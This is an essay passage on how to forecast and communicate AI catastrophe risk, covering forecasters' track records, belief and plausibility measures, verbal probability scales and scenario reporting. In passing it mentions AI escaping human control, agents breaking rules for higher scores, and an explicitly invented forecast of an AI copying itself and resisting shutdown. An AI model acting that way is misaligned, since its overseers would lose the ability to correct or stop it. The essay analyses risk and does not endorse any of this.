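Weekly forecasts allow one check that doesn't require a catastrophe. To be consistent, forecasters who expect their own probability to rise should raise it now. If the dashboard's figure for 2050 rose almost every week for a year, the models probably adjusted too slowly to new evidence. But a figure that barely moves can still be wrong, and 52 weekly forecasts of the same event don't provide 52 separate tests of accuracy.

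### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI capability resolve quickly, and recently most of them have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which the institute's panel predicted the longest 80% task horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

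To rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, the task horizon would have to double about every seven months, which is close to METR's original trend since 2019. At the 131-day doubling time that METR had published in January, it would reach almost six hours. The experts therefore seem to have given too little weight to recent data. Their longer-term forecast was even more cautious. Doubling every seven months would bring AI to eight hours at 80% success in September 2027, but the median expert gave even odds of reaching that level by 2030, and superforecasters said 2028.

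Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, as had Todd in his own forecasts from March 2025. Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

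Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of a rapid path to superintelligence, overestimated the pace of progress. When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A forecaster who relied on the superforecasters instead would probably have been further off.

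These results are less impressive than a list of them suggests, because they all come from the same few years of fast progress. Someone who always guessed that AI would improve quickly would have done well without any skill, and would do badly if progress stalled. We would need results from a slowdown as well as an acceleration to see which forecasters can tell the two apart.

### From capability to catastrophe

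Being right about AI progress doesn't make someone right about its dangers. Suppose Clara gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, while David gives 30% and 40%. If catastrophe can come only through AGI, their overall probabilities are 1.8% and 12%. If AGI then arrives in 2035, Clara's probability of catastrophe becomes 2% and David's becomes 40%. Clara's forecast of AGI was more accurate, but that gives us no reason to prefer her 2% to David's 40%, because AGI's arrival doesn't test what either of them predicted would follow.

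The tournament's results are consistent with this, since participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with how much they worried about catastrophe. People who forecast capability well may still have some relevant skill. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some of them also predicted misalignment (AI behaving in ways its makers did not intend) before it appeared, by reasoning about it. Predicting misalignment is closer to predicting catastrophe than predicting a benchmark score is.

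Nardo mainly argues that the same people have a much worse forecasting record outside technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like* several years before the events it describes. He correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves as they reasoned and then become agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of his political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts failed. He could predict computing power by extending a trend, but there is no similar trend for predicting how a government will react to a frightening accident, and Carlsmith and Soares disagree most about questions of that kind.

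## Putting the forecast into words: numbers, ranges, confidence and scenarios

A probability shows how likely a forecaster thinks an event is, but not how much evidence the estimate rests on. If Kokotajlo had given 50% for both a forecast of computing power and a forecast of politics, readers could not have seen from the numbers that only the first had years of measurements behind it.

### The weight of evidence

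In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished probability from what he called the weight of the evidence, which is roughly how much relevant evidence someone has. New evidence can raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds to the weight.

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. A machine prints "heads" or "tails" when someone presses a button, but nobody has pressed it yet and nobody knows how the machine works. The probability that the next result is heads is 50% for both. If each then gives ten heads in a row, by Laplace's rule the coin's probability of heads rises from 501/1,002 to 511/1,012, or 50.5%, and the machine's rises from 1/2 to 11/12, or 92%.

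Someone who has to bet immediately can ignore the difference, because either bet wins half the time. But someone who may watch one result before betting should choose the machine. They can bet that it will repeat that result and expect to win two times in three, whereas watching another toss of the coin doesn't help them predict the next. A probability based on little evidence is therefore a reason to look for more before deciding, provided that waiting is safe. With AI it may not be safe, because the main disputes about AI's dangers will remain open until it is too late to change course, as Irving (2026) argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

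### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a way to show how much the forecaster doesn't know. Its example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

You know that one of the die's six faces has a star, so your belief that the next roll will show a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. You also know that two faces don't have stars, so the plausibility of a star, meaning what remains after you subtract the evidence against it, is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is your ignorance about the other three faces. Lohn gets a probability of 1/3 by assuming that the hidden faces have the same proportion of stars as the ones you have seen. If you instead gave each hidden face an even chance of having a star, you would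 expect 2.5 stars on the die and get a probability of about 42%. You can calculate belief and plausibility without making either assumption.

For an AI catastrophe, Lohn divides an expert's view into three shares that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Very different views can lead to the same 10%:

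| How much the expert knows | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything relevant | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Half of it | 5% | 45% | 50% | 5% | 55% |
| Almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99% | 0.1% | 99.1% |

A policymaker who hears the first pair, 10% and 10%, should decide whether to accept the risk or pay to reduce it, because further research into its size would waste money. One who hears 0.1% and 99.1% should pay for tests of AI systems and demand access to the companies' data, because almost any finding could change the estimate. Giving a pair of numbers would also distinguish the two meanings of 10% that Axios described, a safety warning and a shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

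Belief and plausibility can also help show what people disagree about. At the start of Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the skeptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief, 0.05%, if the skeptics were half ignorant and the worried group 99.8% ignorant. They would then agree about how much evidence there is for a catastrophe but disagree about how much there is against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the two groups. Interviewers for AI Impacts came closer to asking when they had researchers give a probability of extinction by 2100 and, separately, describe the state of the evidence.

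The remainder matters when experts' forecasts are combined. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance in both cases, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%, because each adds a reason to expect catastrophe and neither has a reason against it. If the rest is belief that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives only 4.2%. Lohn accepts that such rules can produce strange results, and that experts who have read the same papers need a different rule because they are not independent.

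A more serious weakness of Lohn's formula for probability is that it leaves out ignorance. An expert with one faint reason to expect catastrophe and no reason to rule it out would get a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give about 50%. When ignorance is large, the probability depends mostly on the assumption about it. Lohn doesn't claim that his numbers are more accurate than probabilities, since they too are attempts to quantify what nobody knows. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence for the event is and how strong the evidence against it is.

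### When a wide interval is enough

A policymaker might object that 0.1% and 99.1% are no help because they are compatible with both doing nothing and banning AI. Plausibility is high for almost anything that people don't understand, so it can't justify action by itself. Governments have to prioritize. For example, they don't worry much about alien invasions, as Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

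But a wide interval can be enough to make a decision if all of it lies on one side of the point where the decision would change. In the earlier example, a safety rule paid for itself if the yearly risk was above 1 in 8,000 (0.0125%). Someone who thinks the yearly risk is between 0.1% and 5% should support that rule, even though the top of their interval is 50 times the bottom. *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)* recommends stopping the analysis once every plausible estimate leads to the same choice. A commenter on Hanania's article similarly thinks that policy should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, and should aim to make the risk many times smaller.

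The interval doesn't settle a decision when the threshold for acting lies inside it. If a ban on new models were justified only above a yearly risk of 1%, the person with the interval from 0.1% to 5% would not know whether to support it. They could weight the values within the interval, which gives a single probability again. They could always guard against the worst case, but that would justify bans on many other technologies too. Or they could look for more evidence, as Gowers did when he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Some decisions can't wait for more evidence, so an interval works best alongside a single best estimate.

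### Words with numbers behind them

Many forecasters avoid numbers and use words such as "likely", but people can attach very different odds to the same words. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a historian who worked on the estimate at the CIA, what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which surprised the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

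In a 1964 essay, Kent published a scale that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. US intelligence analysts now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which has its own scale, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses another. The table translates five AI risk probabilities given earlier into the phrases of each scale.

| Probability | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
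|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (the skeptics' median) | No term | No term | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) |
| 10% (Hubinger's minimum) | Almost certainly not (2–12%) | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Very unlikely (0–10%) |
| 15% (the middle of Hinton's range) | No term | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Unlikely (0–33%) |
| 50% (Irving) | Chances about even (40–60%) | Roughly even chance (45–55%) | About as likely as not (33–66%) |
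| 70% (Williams) | Probable (63–87%) | Likely (55–80%) | Likely (66–100%) |

These words are poorly suited to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Someone who hears that human extinction is "very unlikely" will probably stop worrying, even if the phrase means a 10% chance. The scales also barely distinguish between small probabilities. The IPCC's lowest term covers both 1% and one in a million, and a government might reasonably treat those two risks very differently.

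Kent mainly required writers to have a range of odds in mind and choose the word that matches it. Coxon's statement that AI "could" kill everyone would not meet this requirement. Kent reserved words like "possible" for cases in which the writer could not give odds, so "could" would fit only if Coxon meant that he was unable to give odds.

ICD 203 requires analysts to explain the basis of their uncertainty, state their assumptions and, where appropriate, name developments that would change their judgment. They must also put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, so that readers don't mistake "high confidence" for a high probability. Under these rules, Hubinger could write that AI is very unlikely to kill all humans by September 2036, then say in a separate sentence that his confidence in this estimate is low because no comparable event has happened. He would also have to say what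 he assumes about governments and what would change his mind.

Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that the computer scientist David Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments worldwide change course. The IPCC defines that phrase as any probability above 50%, so it could mean 51% or 99%. Krueger's forecast includes an event and a condition but no date.

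A panel that followed the IPCC's rules would probably not publish a probability of extinction by AI. The IPCC first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. It combines the two into a level of confidence, and usually states a likelihood only when confidence is high. For extinction by AI, the evidence is limited and agreement is low. The panel could still make firm statements about narrower questions, such as whether AI agents sometimes break rules to get a better score.

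Readers can also misinterpret terms that have official definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people took the IPCC's "very likely", defined as a probability of at least 90%, to mean a considerably lower probability, even when they could look up the definition. Putting the numerical range next to the term brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

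### Scenarios without probabilities

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, takes an approach close to the one the IPCC's rules suggest. It describes how AI might escape human control and the evidence that bears on this, and notes that experts disagree about the likelihood, but gives no probability of its own. It also calls the OECD's four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 plausible, without saying which is most likely. The scenarios range from a stall to an acceleration.

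An international panel has good reasons to describe scenarios without giving their probabilities. Experts who would never agree on a scenario's probability may still agree that it is possible and describe it together. A government can test a plan against all four scenarios and discover, for example, that if progress accelerated, its safety tests would take longer than the time between new models. A panel that gave a 30% chance of acceleration would also be partly forecasting the decisions of the governments it advises, because the future depends partly on what they decide.

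The IPCC gives the last of these reasons for not assigning likelihoods to its emissions scenarios. In 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that readers would then invent their own likelihoods. Many did, and for years researchers and journalists described the highest-emissions scenario as "business as usual", although its designers had not presented it as the most likely future.

The same could happen with AI. One reader may give each of the OECD's scenarios a 25% chance just because there are four of them, and another may remember only the most frightening. A scenario described as "plausible" could have a 2% or a 40% chance. A panel could reduce the confusion without agreeing on exact figures by stating, for instance, that its members give every scenario at least 5%. It could also publish the risk of catastrophe within each scenario and let readers assign their own probabilities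 to the scenarios, as they can with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of slow and rapid progress.

### Whether to give a number in public

The first argument against public probabilities is Gold's objection that they carry false authority. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of an investment strategist who told CNBC there was a 50/50 chance of AI destroying humanity by mid-century. Viewers would naturally have assumed that he had estimated this the way he might estimate the chance of a recession. Hinton's warning that nobody knows how to estimate the risk is also much easier to leave out of a headline than his 10% figure.

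Numbers are also easy to misquote. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) changed Hubinger's date to 2030, as Shendruk had, and put the chance that humans will still exist then at "almost 90 per cent".

*Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post by someone worried about AI, says that people use a high p(doom) to start conversations and show which side they are on, while opponents use "doomer" to dismiss that whole side. The post also warns that most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that an audience asked to accept both a strange claim and a strange way of stating it may reject both. Campaigners convinced the public that nuclear war and climate change were dangerous while mostly keeping their probabilities for academic work. The post therefore recommends ordinary phrases such as "It's risky" for general audiences, and a precisely described event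 for people who are used to probabilities.

"It's risky" can mean a chance of 1% or 90%. Two people can both say it and disagree almost completely, as Kent's colleagues did, and no event could prove either of them wrong. A reader commenting on *Stop talking about p(doom)* recalls Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, saying that people argue over yes or no by default. Arguing over a number between 0 and 1 is an improvement.

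Giving numbers can also show that a disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, expecting a debate. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil thought it about 20% likely. In words, Kokotajlo thought this likely and Erdil thought it unlikely, but with the numbers in front of them, they agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needed a plan in either case.

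The objections are strongest against a bare percentage and the label p(doom), and forecasters can meet most of them by rewording the forecast. Putting the event, date and number in one sentence makes it harder for a journalist to separate them. Adding "this is my own estimate, and many researchers give 1% or less" reduces the number's false authority. Someone with no basis for a figure can still make a claim that others can dispute, such as "I think this is far more dangerous than any nuclear reactor we would allow". That is better than inventing a percentage and more informative than calling AI risky.

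### Two real statements in full

Irving's estimate became known as a coin flip because he made the comparison himself in a video interview with Palisade Research, according to SMARTmania. The comparison is misleading about the weight of the evidence behind his estimate, since people know more about coins than about almost any other source of chance. According to the Ukrainian news site Главред, relaying the *Express*, Irving put the risk at 10–90% a few years ago and felt unable to be more precise, but later decided that it was most honest to give the middle of the range. In Lohn's terms, that range might be a belief of 10% and a plausibility of 90%, though Irving did not describe it that way.

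With the gaps marked, his forecast would read:

In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving put the chance that AI smarter than humans kills everyone at about 50%, the midpoint of a range from 10% to 90%. He gave no date by which this would happen, but said that people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide whether it does. He based the estimate on two claims: fundamental disputes about AI safety remain open, and nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work. He does not expect to go below 10% or above 90% before the outcome is known. He did not say what policies the estimate assumes or what evidence would move him within that range.

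The two to ten years are a deadline for action, and the deaths could come later. Irving lists human actions among the things that affect the odds, so the 50% is probably an overall probability that allows for a pause, but he doesn't give separate figures for a world with a pause and a world without one. The two figures might be far apart, because he told 80,000 Hours that an agreement among fewer than ten people could probably slow AI down. His argument about the companies' plans, made in the same interview and summarized in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, is that humans can usually correct a model's mistakes while it is less intelligent than they are, but beyond that point models will increasingly decide the feedback that trains their successors.

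Christiano's 50/50 forecast is about a takeover and is conditional, so it differs from the other forecast, although a headline could describe both in the same words.

Dario Amodei's 10–25% comes from a 2023 podcast interview, in which he included harm from AI itself, from people or countries that misuse it, and from conflicts that it causes:

In 2023, Dario Amodei estimated a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, whether through AI systems themselves, misuse or conflict. He gave no date, conditions or method for the estimate, and he did not explain the range or say what evidence would change it.

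This event is much broader than extinction, so newspapers that list Amodei beside Irving understate how far apart they are. Irving gives extinction a 50% probability, so he must give a civilization-scale catastrophe at least 50%. That is at least twice the top of Amodei's range, if they had the same period in mind. In 2025 Amodei gave Axios the single figure of 25%, which might mean that he had become more worried or had merely simplified his range.

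A range needs an explanation because people use ranges for different purposes. The DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was asked in 2011 about extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. He answered, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," according to ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*. He gave a range because he didn't know. Other people give one because their estimate varies from day to day, or to cover their colleagues' opinions. Leiss and Smith sensibly plot ranges as ranges in *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*.

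### A complete forecast

Some forecasts of AI progress already include most of what a clear probability statement needs. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Each date comes with reasons why AGI might arrive earlier or later, such as AI speeding up its own development or a shortage of computing power, so readers can see how uncertain the writer is and why.

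A forecast of loss of control can do the same. This one is invented, and so are its numbers:

> I think there is a 6% chance that, by 31 December 2035, an AI system keeps running for a year while its developer and the government of a G20 country are both trying to shut it down. This is the average of two cases I consider equally likely. If the US and China are both enforcing a legal cap on the computing power used to train a model by the end of 2028, I put the chance at 2%. If they are not, I put it at 10%. I reached these figures by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. The lowest values I take seriously for every step give 0.7%, and the highest give 20%. My confidence is low. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that AI agents sometimes do things nobody authorized, but I know of no good evidence about how long one could keep running while a government hunted for it. I would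 raise my forecast to 15% if independent testers showed that an AI could copy itself and obtain its own computers without human help. I would lower it to 3% if much more capable agents had caused no serious incident by the end of 2029. (Emma, 1 December 2026)

Emma would publish her steps with the forecast. The ranges are in brackets, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

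| Step, by the end of 2035 | No cap | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can copy itself and obtain computers without human help | 50% (30–70%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| One does so against its developer's wishes | 40% (20–60%) | 25% (10–40%) |
| It runs for a year while its developer and a government try to shut it down | 50% (20–70%) | 40% (20–60%) |
| All three | 10% (1.2–29%) | 2% (0.2–9.6%) |

Emma's first sentence still makes sense if a newspaper prints nothing else. Her two updates follow from the table. Making the first step certain raises the average to 15%, and halving the probability of the second step lowers it to 3%. The range from 0.7% to 20% is wide because it assumes she has erred in the same direction on every step. A critic who thinks governments would almost always find and shut down a runaway AI can replace both figures in the third row with 5%, which lowers the overall probability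 to 0.6%.
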